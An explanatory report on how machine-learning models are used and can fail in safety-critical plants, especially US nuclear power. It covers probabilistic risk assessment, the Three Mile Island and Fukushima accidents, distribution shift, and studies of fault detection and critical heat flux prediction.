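# Reliability and failure modes of machine-learning systems in safety-critical industrial settings

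## What does machine learning do in industrial plants, and what would make it reliable?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Power stations, refineries and chemical works use it to search documents, monitor machinery for wear, interpret inspection images, approximate slow physics calculations and, in some plants, adjust the process. Most software errors waste time or money, but in a plant that holds high-pressure steam, flammable gas or radioactive fuel, an error can also remove one of the protections that keep a fault from hurting people. Engineers need to know how likely such an error is before they rely on the program.

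A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, developers collect inputs together with the right outputs (say, vibration readings from a pump, each with a note of whether the pump was sound). An algorithm then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and its right answer, n is the number of examples, and L is a penalty for the gap between the model's output and that answer. The developers hold back some examples as a test set and score the finished model on those. The score forecasts later performance only if later inputs resemble the test set, in kind and in proportion. Developers normally freeze the parameters before delivery, so the plant runs a fixed function.

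Some models are easier to score than others, depending on what they produce. A discriminative model sorts inputs into classes, as when an object detector marks cracks in a photograph, and a developer can count its right and wrong labels. A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, produces new text or images that resemble its training data, and an expert has to read and judge each answer. A set of slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, compares the two types and lists harder-to-pinpoint accuracy as a drawback of generative models (EPRI, 2025).

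### From document search to control

Document search is the use furthest removed from the machinery. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, finds passages relevant to a question and has a language model write an answer from them. A wrong answer does harm only if someone uses it in a work order, a procedure or a submission to the regulator. Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, reported that a tool EPRI is building to search its records on dismantling old plants answered 80% of expert-prepared questions correctly or partly correctly. The other 20% of answers were not even partly correct, and the score does not separate fully correct answers from partly correct ones. Engineers can use such a tool if they check its sources, and EPRI's separate troubleshooting chatbot gives the document and page number behind its answers for that purpose. Longer output is harder to check. FedScoop's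 *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a US Department of Energy team had AI turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day.

Nuclear plants also write a report on every defect they find, even a cracked pavement, and someone has to decide which reports matter. A model that sorts these reports can misclassify a serious defect as routine, which delays its repair. The utility Exelon presented work on automating this sorting in 2021, according to the agendas of the *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

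In condition monitoring, a model learns from sensor readings how temperatures, pressures and vibrations move together when equipment is healthy, and it flags departures from that pattern. It can raise a false alarm, which wastes a technician's day, or miss a fault, which leaves a worn part in service. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a tool from Blue Wave AI Labs indicated that certain sensors at Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, had drifted out of calibration, and that plant staff confirmed this at the next calibration cycle. That is good evidence about the sensors the tool flagged, but engineers can learn its miss rate only by calibrating the sensors it passed as good. Blue Wave estimates that its tools save more than $1.6 million per reactor each year, but that figure also covers fuel planning and doesn't measure missed faults.

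Fault diagnosis goes a step further and names a cause. A wrong diagnosis can send the crew to the wrong valve while the real fault continues. A diagnosis sent to the control room during a disturbance becomes operator advice, and operators may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne National Laboratory that combines PRO-AID, a diagnostic program, with generative AI to make diagnoses easier for operators to understand. No commercial nuclear plant had adopted the tool when Slashdot, a technology news site, covered it in April 2025.

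Inspection models are used to find cracks in welds and concrete. In ultrasonic testing, an examiner sends sound pulses into metal and reads the echoes, most of which come from undamaged metal. Czeszumska explains that EPRI's model marks the regions that need careful review so that the examiner can concentrate on them. This focus creates a danger, because a crack outside the marked regions gets less human attention than it did before.

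A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slower physics simulation, and its errors can cause harm without any visible failure. Closely related models learn from laboratory measurements instead. An international benchmark on the NRC's workshop agenda in September 2025 covers critical heat flux, the heat flow at which a film of vapour starts to insulate a fuel rod from its cooling water. If a model overestimates this limit, analysts overestimate the fuel's safety margin, and the same error enters every calculation that uses the model.

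Control is the last step because the model's output moves a valve or a control rod with no person in between. In nuclear power, it is still at the trial stage. One example is the AI-driven autonomous reactor that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA plan to demonstrate, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

A model can move along this range without any change to its code, because the consequences of its errors depend on what people stop doing once they rely on it. Suppose a station installs a monitor to help schedule maintenance, and a few years later uses its fault-free readings to justify calibrating safety sensors half as often. A fault that the monitor misses can now leave a protection system unable to detect a dangerous condition.

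### What US nuclear plants use in 2026

Machine learning in industrial plants is currently used mostly for work with documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 report in *IEEE Spectrum* that AI tools were offered at nearly all of the 94 US reactors during 2026 and adopted at most of them. The best-known tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), from the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported its release to the whole fleet on 18 August. Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets performance standards for the plants, as sponsor and EPRI as project manager. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association, is among the technical contributors. Austin labelled all the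 screenshots in that presentation as unverified output.

NIVA has two parts so far: one answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and the other searches past events at plants by meaning instead of by keyword. The retrieval models behind them were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, and the pilot lasted six months, with Constellation's 21 reactors among the early users. Atomic Canyon had installed an earlier product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 2024. The plant's owner wanted to cut document searches from hours to seconds, as Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reports. A rival company, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 US partners, and Southern Nuclear has built its own assistants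 for preparing maintenance work, according to American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. These figures cover access and customers, not daily use.

*Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025), a nuclear trade association's presentation to an NRC workshop, reports hundreds of use cases across all plant departments. Many are for finding information or automating routine administration, with a person validating the output and making the decision. Many of these uses fall outside NRC requirements.

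The Nuclearn and NIVA language models do not control power plants, and *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, says that they "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Nuclearn's tools do more than paperwork, however. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work orders and defect reports to help staff diagnose alarms from live equipment as they come in. The company says that several plants already run it, though people still make the decisions. Atomic Canyon plans a late-2026 pilot of a troubleshooting assistant that will suggest likely points of failure for engineers to check against plant records. Nuclear Engineering International writes that the work at Diablo Canyon proved the technology free of dangerous errors, but it gives no error counts. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating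 decisions for a very long time, according to remarks carried in Chinese in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*.

Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms cover the same technologies.

### A generator that has to start

Engineers had terms for describing protection systems long before machine learning, and an emergency diesel generator illustrates most of them. A safety function is something a plant must achieve to prevent harm, such as, in a nuclear plant, stopping the chain reaction, cooling the fuel or keeping radioactive material inside. Cooling needs electricity, so if the plant loses its connection to the grid, emergency diesel generators have to start and take over the load. The loss of the grid is a demand, an occasion on which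 a safety function must act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails when a demand occurs. If a generator failed to start on 2 of 400 comparable occasions, its estimated probability of failure on demand would be 0.005.

Nuclear plants use defence in depth, which means having several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to an accident. If the first generator fails, the plant still has a second generator, batteries, often a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, and finally the containment building around the reactor. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure probabilities of these barriers into a figure for the whole plant.

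A machine-learning model could read the engine's vibration and temperature during every run and judge whether the engine is failing. The model's operating profile is the kinds of input it receives and how often each occurs. Nearly all the runs are scheduled tests, many of them gentle, with the engine lubricated beforehand and the load raised in stages. A few are fast starts onto heavy load, as after a real loss of grid power. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new set of fuel injectors could cause it, as could a technician refitting the vibration sensor a few inches from its old position. A rare event is a fault, transient or accident so infrequent that the plant's own records hold few or no examples of it. One example is a bearing seizing during a real emergency run, which is also the event the plant would most want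 the model for.

### Why the statistics of worn parts do not carry over

Engineers developed classical reliability methods for components that break. Engines of the same make differ slightly, corrode and wear, so they fail at different times. Engineers can't predict when a particular engine will fail, but they can count failures across many engines. Suppose that hidden faults arise in a standby generator at a constant rate λ and that staff test it every T hours. A fault goes undiscovered for half an interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With one fault per 100,000 hours and a monthly test (T = 720), that probability is 0.0036. If two generators fail independently, both will be unavailable on between one and two of every 100,000 demands. Testing more often or adding a third generator lowers the probability further.

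Almost none of this reasoning survives the move to a fixed model. The parameters do not corrode. Give the model the same input twice and it returns the same answer, right or wrong. Its failures are systematic: they belong to particular inputs, and each of those inputs produces the failure every time it arrives. What is random is which inputs arrive. If p(x) is the share of input x in the operating profile, and q(x) is 1 where the model errs and 0 where it does not, then

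probability of failure = Σ p(x) q(x).

The model determines q, and the plant and its surroundings determine p. Many chatbots choose words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways, so for them q(x) lies between 0 and 1. It still depends on the question and does not change with use. The sensors and computers around a model do age, so the older statistics still apply to them.

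Three habits from hardware testing then stop working. Repeating a test adds confidence in an engine because each start is a fresh chance for a worn part to fail, but a thousand repeats of one recorded input count as a single test of the model. Adding a second copy of the model doesn't help either, because a copy that receives the same readings makes the same mistake at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. Thirdly, the failure probability can change overnight even if the model doesn't, because p has changed. These problems also apply to ordinary software, whose failures engineers have long treated as systematic. But a programmer can usually trace a wrong output to a line of code and say which other inputs will trigger it, whereas a trained model has no such line, and its developers do not have a list of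 the inputs on which q(x) is 1.

### Usually right, and safe when wrong

In an example with invented numbers, gentle test runs make up 99% of the generator model's inputs, and the model errs on 0.1% of them. Fast starts make up the other 1%, and it errs on 20% of those, mostly by mistaking a healthy engine's rough vibration for a failing bearing. The overall error is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.7% accuracy, because accuracy is the share of right answers on a given set of inputs. Reliability is the probability that the model works correctly under stated conditions, and for the fast starts of an emergency that probability is 80%.

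Safety is a property of the whole plant, so an automatic trip, which shuts down a machine to protect it, can work exactly as its designer specified every time and still make the plant less safe. If a nuclear station let the model stop an emergency diesel generator whenever it reported a failing bearing, the model would shut down a healthy generator in close to one emergency in five, just when the fuel needs cooling. The station could lose both generators if the second had the same model and a similar vibration. If the station instead sent the model's reports to a maintenance engineer after the run, the model would be wrong just as often, but the engine would keep running and a false alarm would lead only to an afternoon's unnecessary inspection. US nuclear plants already apply this reasoning to simpler devices. During an emergency start, they bypass most of the automatic trips that would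 protect a diesel from damage, because it is better to ruin the engine after it has run for long enough than to save it by stopping early.

To call the generator model reliable, its supplier would have to state what the model is for, how often each kind of run occurs, and how often the model errs on each kind. The evidence would also have to include enough fast starts to support the error rate given for them. The 99.7% figure includes none of this information. EPRI's 80% has the same limitation when applied to a working plant, because experts assembled the questions in advance, and an engineer dealing with a degraded pump will ask different ones.

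## Why does nuclear safety depend on events that almost never happen?

A nuclear plant is almost always in conditions that cannot harm anyone outside it. The main danger is damage to the reactor core, and a common safety goal is to limit this to about once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage is too rare for a plant to measure its frequency by counting cases, as it does with failed starts of a diesel generator, so analysts calculate the frequency from estimates of how often disruptions occur and how likely each barrier is to fail when they do. A machine-learning model's errors in a few rare situations can therefore matter more than all its routine errors combined.

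### From a broken pipe to a release

According to the NRC, probabilistic risk assessment addresses three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts start with the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of the grid, and estimate how often each one occurs per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

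For each initiating event they draw an event tree. According to NRC's *Event tree*, this diagram branches at each plant system, depending on whether the system works or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage. Those endings are the end states. To find the probability of a failure at a branch, analysts usually draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failed system to the combinations of pumps, valves and power supplies that could have caused it. The total is

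risk = Σ fᵢ pᵢ Cᵢ,

where fᵢ is the frequency of the initiating event on path i, pᵢ is the probability that the barriers on that path fail once the event has happened, and Cᵢ is the harm at the end of the path. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines risk in this way in IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, but it prefers to report probabilities and consequences separately because both can be very uncertain. The sum also hides a difference that people care about: an accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years contributes as much as one that kills a single person every ten years.

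A small pipe break, for example, lets cooling water escape, so the reactor has to shut down, pumps have to inject replacement water, and the containment building has to hold in any radioactive material that leaves the fuel. Pipe breaks are too rare for plant records to show how often they happen. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) therefore uses structured expert judgement for breaks of different sizes. The calculation below uses a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, roughly the value for small breaks in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk assessment of US reactors.

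The assumed failure probability for the pumps is 1 in 1,000 per demand. This is the ceiling for safety systems in Canada, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), an overview of practice in more than twenty countries and organisations. The assumed failure probability for the containment is 1 in 10, a guideline described in NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

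| What happens after the break | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Injection works, and the core survives | 0.001 × 0.999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Injection fails, and the containment holds | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 9 in 10 million |
| Injection and containment both fail | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |

The table leaves out the branch in which the reactor fails to shut down. Two of its inputs are regulatory ceilings, so it illustrates the method and does not describe a particular plant. A full assessment repeats the calculation for many initiating events and adds up the frequencies of the paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency.

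### How safe regulators expect a reactor to be

Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living near a plant face from all other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These goals are hard to apply to a single plant, so the NRC uses two simpler measures instead. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large radioactive release before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000. At the core-damage limit, the 94 US reactors would together average about one such accident a century.

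The 1986 policy also included a guideline that the chance of a large release be no more than 1 in 1,000,000. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

Other countries choose different targets for core damage frequency. Gordon and colleagues describe 1 in 100,000 as a common benchmark, but Japan's objective is 1 in 10,000 and the Dutch limit is 1 in 1,000,000. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. The IAEA suggests 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for future ones, and it expects accident management to make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage.

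The reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, has to be far more dependable than most equipment because demands on it are fairly common. Canada expects shutdown to fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* reviewed about 15,000 reported events from 1984 to 1995 and estimated a failure probability of 2.2 in 100,000 for one common American design. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of that probability. Nearly half of the total came from the possible loss of two circuit cards in supposedly separate halves of the system. Including operators' use of the manual trip button lowered the estimate by three quarters, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards. If a diagnostic aid led operators not to press the button, that reduction would be lost.

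Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, states in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) that the lowest failure probability an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system is 1 in 10,000 per demand. Without a robust justification, the operator should claim no better than about 3 in 10. A function that needs 1 in 100,000 therefore cannot rely on one computer alone, whether or not its software learned from data.

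### An error that average accuracy cannot show

Suppose that a control room has a diagnostic aid that makes 10,000 routine judgements a year, and that accidents occur once in 1,000 years. Over those 1,000 years, the aid makes 10 million routine judgements and one judgement about an accident. Now suppose that its accuracy on accidents drops from 90% to zero. The expected number of right answers falls by 0.9, so its average accuracy changes by

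0.9 / 10,000,001 ≈ 0.00000009,

or about 9 in 100 million. No realistic test on routine records could detect the change. The frequency of misdiagnosed accidents, however, rises from 0.001 × 0.1, which is 1 in 10,000 per year, to 0.001 × 1, which is 1 in 1,000. If the plant doubled the number of routine judgements, the effect on average accuracy would halve and the danger would stay the same.

The lower of these frequencies equals the NRC's goal for core damage, and the higher is ten times the goal. But a misdiagnosis doesn't always lead to core damage, because automatic systems may start the cooling pumps regardless of the aid's diagnosis, and the crew may notice that the diagnosis doesn't match their instruments. If the other barriers prevent core damage in 99 of every 100 misdiagnosed accidents, and a correct diagnosis always prevents it, the aid's errors add 1 in 1,000,000 per year to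 the core damage frequency at 90% accuracy and 1 in 100,000 per year at zero accuracy.

That second contribution, from one piece of software, would still be a tenth of the goal. In 1985, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. Some countries also limit how much a change to the plant may increase core damage frequency. The increase here is 9 in 1,000,000, which is above the Czech threshold of 5 in 1,000,000 for allowing a change. In South Korea, it would call for a detailed assessment, judging by the criteria that Gordon and colleagues list.

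This argument depends mainly on the assumption that other barriers work 99 times in 100. Two accidents show how that assumption can be wrong.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began with an ordinary fault. The pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

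The operators also watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. The level was high because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency pumps while the core was running short of water, and about half of the core melted.

The crew were unfamiliar with the combination of falling pressure and a rising water level in the pressuriser. In normal operation, that level is a good guide to how much water the whole system holds, and the crew had not practised for a leak at the top of the pressuriser. A machine-learning model trained on the plant's normal records would probably have learned to judge the amount of water from the level too, and it would have scored very well on those records.

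The accident changed the content and standing of risk models. Analysts had to give more attention to small leaks, and to operators who take a wrong action for a sensible reason as well as those who fail to act. Within two months, the advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals, and two official inquiries later urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for vulnerabilities to severe accidents. It did not require probabilistic risk assessment, but most plants used it, though the quality of the assessments varied.

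### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which had been designed for one of about 6 metres. It flooded generators, switchgear and, at two of the three reactors, the batteries. Operators in the darkened control room connected car batteries to get readings from their instruments, but all three cores melted.

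Operators at Three Mile Island had misleading readings, while those at Fukushima had hardly any. A diagnostic model at Fukushima would have had no better information than the operators, even if its computer had kept power. Designers were surprised that one wave defeated barriers they had treated as separate. Two independent generators are very unlikely to be unavailable at the same time, but that low probability no longer applies once seawater reaches both.

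Since the Fukushima accident, risk analysts have put more work into floods and other external hazards, and into accidents that affect several reactors or spent-fuel pools at once. Gordon and colleagues still count these combined risks among the field's emerging challenges. Japan's regulator now also has an objective for land contamination, under which a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137 should occur no more than once in a million reactor-years. The accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, a harm that the American health objectives do not cover. In 2013 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered changing how it treats economic damage and chose to update its cost-benefit guidance, but its safety goal policy still has its 1986 wording.

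### The cost of shutting down too often

A model that trips the plant at the slightest sign of trouble creates risks of its own. Reactor fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so every shutdown places a demand on the cooling systems. A sudden shutdown can also disturb the grid, which the plant then needs for power. If the model stops a feedwater pump or the turbine, the reactor protection system may have to act as well. For this reason, ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) explains, British guidance treats equipment as relevant to safety if its failure could place a demand on a safety system.

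The risk from a needless trip depends on the state of the plant at that moment. Suppose that either of two independent systems can cool the core after a trip and that each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. A needless trip then has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing core damage. In the earlier example, keeping the diagnostic aid at 90% accuracy instead of zero reduced the chance of core damage by 9 in 1,000,000 per year, so nine needless trips a year would cancel the benefit. If one cooling system is out of service for maintenance, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000 per trip, and a single needless trip would cancel more than a century of that benefit. These figures are invented and leave out common-cause failures, which would make each trip more dangerous. The trade-off is hard to avoid because a detector for rare faults tends to raise far more false alarms than true ones.

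### Can anyone trust such small numbers?

Risk models are least certain about the events that matter most. The NRC's advisory committee conceded in 1987 that analysts have a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". It attributed this to variable data, doubts about whether the data apply, gaps in understanding of the physics, and the impossibility of a complete analysis. In 1990 the NRC decided that the uncertainties were too large for it to use its numerical objectives as licensing requirements.

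Before Idaho National Laboratory's protection-system study, estimates of the same failure probability ranged from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. In most of them, trip breaker failures were the main cause. Using operating data, the laboratory found that these failures contributed less than 10% of the probability, assuming that operators did not shut the reactor down manually.

The world's accident record also cannot show whether existing plants meet the IAEA's target rate for severe accidents. The IAEA counted about 8,700 reactor-years of experience by the late 1990s. If only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are included, the rate was one severe accident per 4,350 reactor-years, more than twice what the target allows. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 36,000 reactor-years to one per 1,200, so the true rate could have been above or below the target.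 Plants have also changed since those accidents.

Analysts can learn from near misses, which are much more common than accidents. In precursor analysis, they take a real event, set the probability of whatever failed to 1, and use the event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. If 20 such events in 1,000 reactor-years had an average chance of 1 in 1,000, the implied core damage frequency would be 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The NRC applied this method to events from 1980 and 1981 to estimate an industry average. Near misses can also give specific warnings. A relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before a similar valve did at Three Mile Island, but the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. The method's weakness is that it calculates the chance of further failures using the same risk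 model whose accuracy is in doubt.

Engineers also leave margins so that equipment can withstand worse conditions than they calculate. More broadly, defence in depth limits how much safety depends on any one estimate. When the advisory committee proposed separate limits for core melt and for large releases in 1980, it argued that nobody could show with high confidence that melting was much rarer than 1 in 10,000, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The containment therefore had to be good even if the core was unlikely to melt. Fukushima is the strongest evidence against relying too heavily on defence in depth, because extra barriers add little protection when a single cause can disable them all.

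Comparisons between designs are often more reliable than absolute figures, because an error common to both estimates cancels out. For example, a diagnostic aid that is wrong about every accident produces ten times as many misdiagnoses as one that is wrong about a tenth of them, even if nobody knows whether accidents happen once in 100 years or once in 10,000.

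## How does a model fail when the plant differs from its training data?

Conditions in a plant change after developers test a model. Crews replace pumps, sensors drift, cooling water warms up in summer, and fuel changes as it burns. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, notes that developers tailored most earlier nuclear applications to specific scenarios. Such a model keeps running after the plant has changed, and any wrong answers it gives look the same as correct ones.

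### Three kinds of distribution shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. For example, a model may be trained to detect clogged pump screens on data from January to May, then used in August, when the water is warmer. A clogged screen still restricts the flow in the same way, but the training data contains no examples at that temperature.

In label shift, each condition looks the same as before but becomes more or less common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of worn pump bearings and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. If one bearing in 1,000 is worn, about 8% of the alarms are real. If the pumps age until one bearing in 100 is worn, about 48% are real. Staff who have learned to dismiss the alarms would then be wrong nearly half the time, even though the detector has not changed.

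In concept shift, the same input comes to mean something else, as the pressuriser level did at Three Mile Island after the relief valve stuck open. Everyday cases are common. A temperature sensor that has drifted to read five degrees low makes an overheating bearing look healthy, and a replacement pump that draws more current can look like a worn version of the old one. In a pressurised-water reactor, operators remove boron from the coolant as the fuel burns, so the same rise in coolant temperature reduces power more at the end of a fuel cycle than at the start.

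One change in a plant can cause covariate shift, label shift and concept shift together. A new pump may run in a different range and fail less often, and the same reading may indicate a different condition. Engineers can find covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones. Concept shift is harder to find because the inputs may look ordinary, in which case engineers can detect it only from the true outcomes.

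### Correcting an error rate for new conditions

If engineers know how the conditions have changed, they can sometimes work out the new error rate from old records. Let p_train(x, y) be how often input x occurs together with outcome y in the source of the training data, and p_use(x, y) how often the pair occurs in the plant. The expected loss in use is

∫∫ L(f(x), y) p_use(x, y) dx dy = ∫∫ w(x, y) L(f(x), y) p_train(x, y) dx dy,

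where w = p_use / p_train. Each old record counts more if its conditions have become more common and less if they have become rarer. The records should be ones that the developers held back from training, since a model's errors on its own training examples are usually too low. In pure covariate shift, the relation between x and y cancels out of the ratio, so engineers can estimate w from the inputs alone.

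The hypothetical diesel-generator model erred on 0.1% of gentle runs and 20% of fast starts, and fast starts made up 1% of its inputs. If they rise to 10%, reweighting the existing records gives the new error rate without collecting more data. Each fast start gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and each gentle run gets 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. The error rate becomes 0.91 × 0.99 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 2.1%, which is seven times the original 0.3%.

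Large weights make the estimate less certain, however. If the station has 1,000 records, including 10 fast starts, and fast starts become half of all runs, each of those 10 records gets a weight of 50. A standard measure, (Σw)² / Σw², gives the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. Here it falls from 1,000 to about 40.

The method fails completely where p_train is zero. Suppose that fast starts in freezing weather make up 2% of runs in use and that the records contain none. The ratio would require dividing by zero, so the loss has to be split in two:

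∫∫ w L p_train dx dy (conditions in the records) + ∫∫ L p_use dx dy (conditions absent from them).

The records contain no information about the second part, which could be anything from 0 to 0.02 if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Two models could give the same answer on every record even if one is right on every freezing start and the other is wrong on all of them. Reweighting cannot reveal this difference because there are no records of freezing starts to weight. Engineers need either new data or a reason, such as a physical law, to expect a certain behaviour during those starts.

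### Equal scores, different answers

Training selects one function from the many that fit the records about equally well. Suppose a plant's records show screens clogging only in spring, with the pump's pressure falling each time. A model could detect the clogging from the pressure or from the outside temperature. Both versions would score perfectly on the spring records, but only the one that uses pressure would work in autumn. Training minimises average error and does not favour the signal that is physically connected to the fault.

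A study at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey shows that fault detectors with similar scores can perform differently when conditions change. Four pumps there send water from a cooling-tower basin through the condenser, and each has a screen to catch debris. A clogged screen reduces the flow, which lowers the plant's output and can damage the pump, though the system has no safety function. Ifeanyi and Coble's *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training* uses data from the first five months of 2014 and of 2018, when clogging at one pump was most frequent. Each sample covers ten days of hourly readings from 69 signals. The 2014 data contain 7 faulty and 23 healthy samples, and the 2018 data 4 faulty and 18 healthy.

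Ifeanyi and Coble compared three methods that learn from healthy samples and then score how abnormal each new sample is. Principal component analysis reduces the readings to their main linear patterns, rebuilds them from those patterns and uses the rebuilding error as the score. An autoencoder does the same with a neural network, which can also learn nonlinear patterns. Deep centred embedding trains a network to place healthy samples close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. For each method, the alarm threshold was the 98th percentile of scores on a set of healthy samples. Because that set was small, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

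All three methods performed almost perfectly when the training and test data came from the same year. When the data from both years were mixed, principal component analysis misclassified one healthy and one faulty sample, and the neural networks still did well. But when Ifeanyi and Coble trained the methods on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2018, principal component analysis did worst. The autoencoder recognised most healthy samples but had trouble detecting faulty ones, which is the more dangerous error because operators would get no alarm. Deep centred embedding classified every sample correctly, but only after Ifeanyi and Coble adjusted its threshold.

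A plant that began using the detector in January 2018 would have had no faulty samples from that year to guide the threshold adjustment, and Ifeanyi and Coble give no rule for choosing a new threshold in advance. They also report no such adjustment for the other two methods. Their result supports the narrower claim that deep centred embedding gave the faulty samples more extreme scores than the healthy ones. If the test used all 22 samples from 2018, a random ranking would put the four faulty ones on top with a probability of 1 in 7,315, so the separation is probably real. The error rates are much less certain. At 95% confidence, detecting all 4 faults is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%, and classifying all 18 healthy samples correctly is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. In the abstract of a later dissertation, *Prognostics and Health Management of Nuclear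 Power Plant Systems*, Ifeanyi (2025) repeats the claim that the method generalises but does not mention the threshold adjustment.

Another weakness is that each faulty sample runs from five days before the reported cleaning to five days after it, while the healthy samples contain no maintenance. A pump that stops for cleaning may look abnormal whatever the state of its screen, so the detectors could have been responding partly to the cleaning. Because the faulty samples include readings from after the problem was dealt with, the study also does not show that any of the methods would have given an early warning.

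Ifeanyi and Coble investigated why the two neural networks differed. Eight of the ten most important signals were the same for both, and the top five were in the same order. The least important signals did not overlap, which they think helped deep centred embedding to generalise. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they used a different measure of importance for each network. If it is right, an engineer who checked only the main signals would have found the two models almost identical.

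### Outside the range of the measurements

Laboratory data allow a cleaner test than data from Hope Creek, where nobody can list everything that changed between 2014 and 2018. In the laboratory, researchers know which conditions the training data lack. The best-studied nuclear example is critical heat flux, the limit analysts use to calculate a fuel rod's safety margin.

Extrapolation, or predicting outside the training conditions, is easy to overlook. The simplest check is whether each input lies between its lowest and highest training values. But if the training data have high pressure only with low flow, and low pressure only with high flow, a case with high pressure and high flow passes this check even though no experiment came near it. A stricter check is whether the case lies inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points. In *Deployment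 of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025), all 2,458 test points passed the simple check, but 66 lay outside the hull.

A model may lose little accuracy when conditions fall only slightly outside its training data. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) compares 2,307 test points inside the hull of the training data with 151 outside it. The mean relative error was higher outside for both models tested, but the share of errors above 10% was only slightly larger. The points outside came from the same collection of experiments as the training data, so their conditions were not very different.

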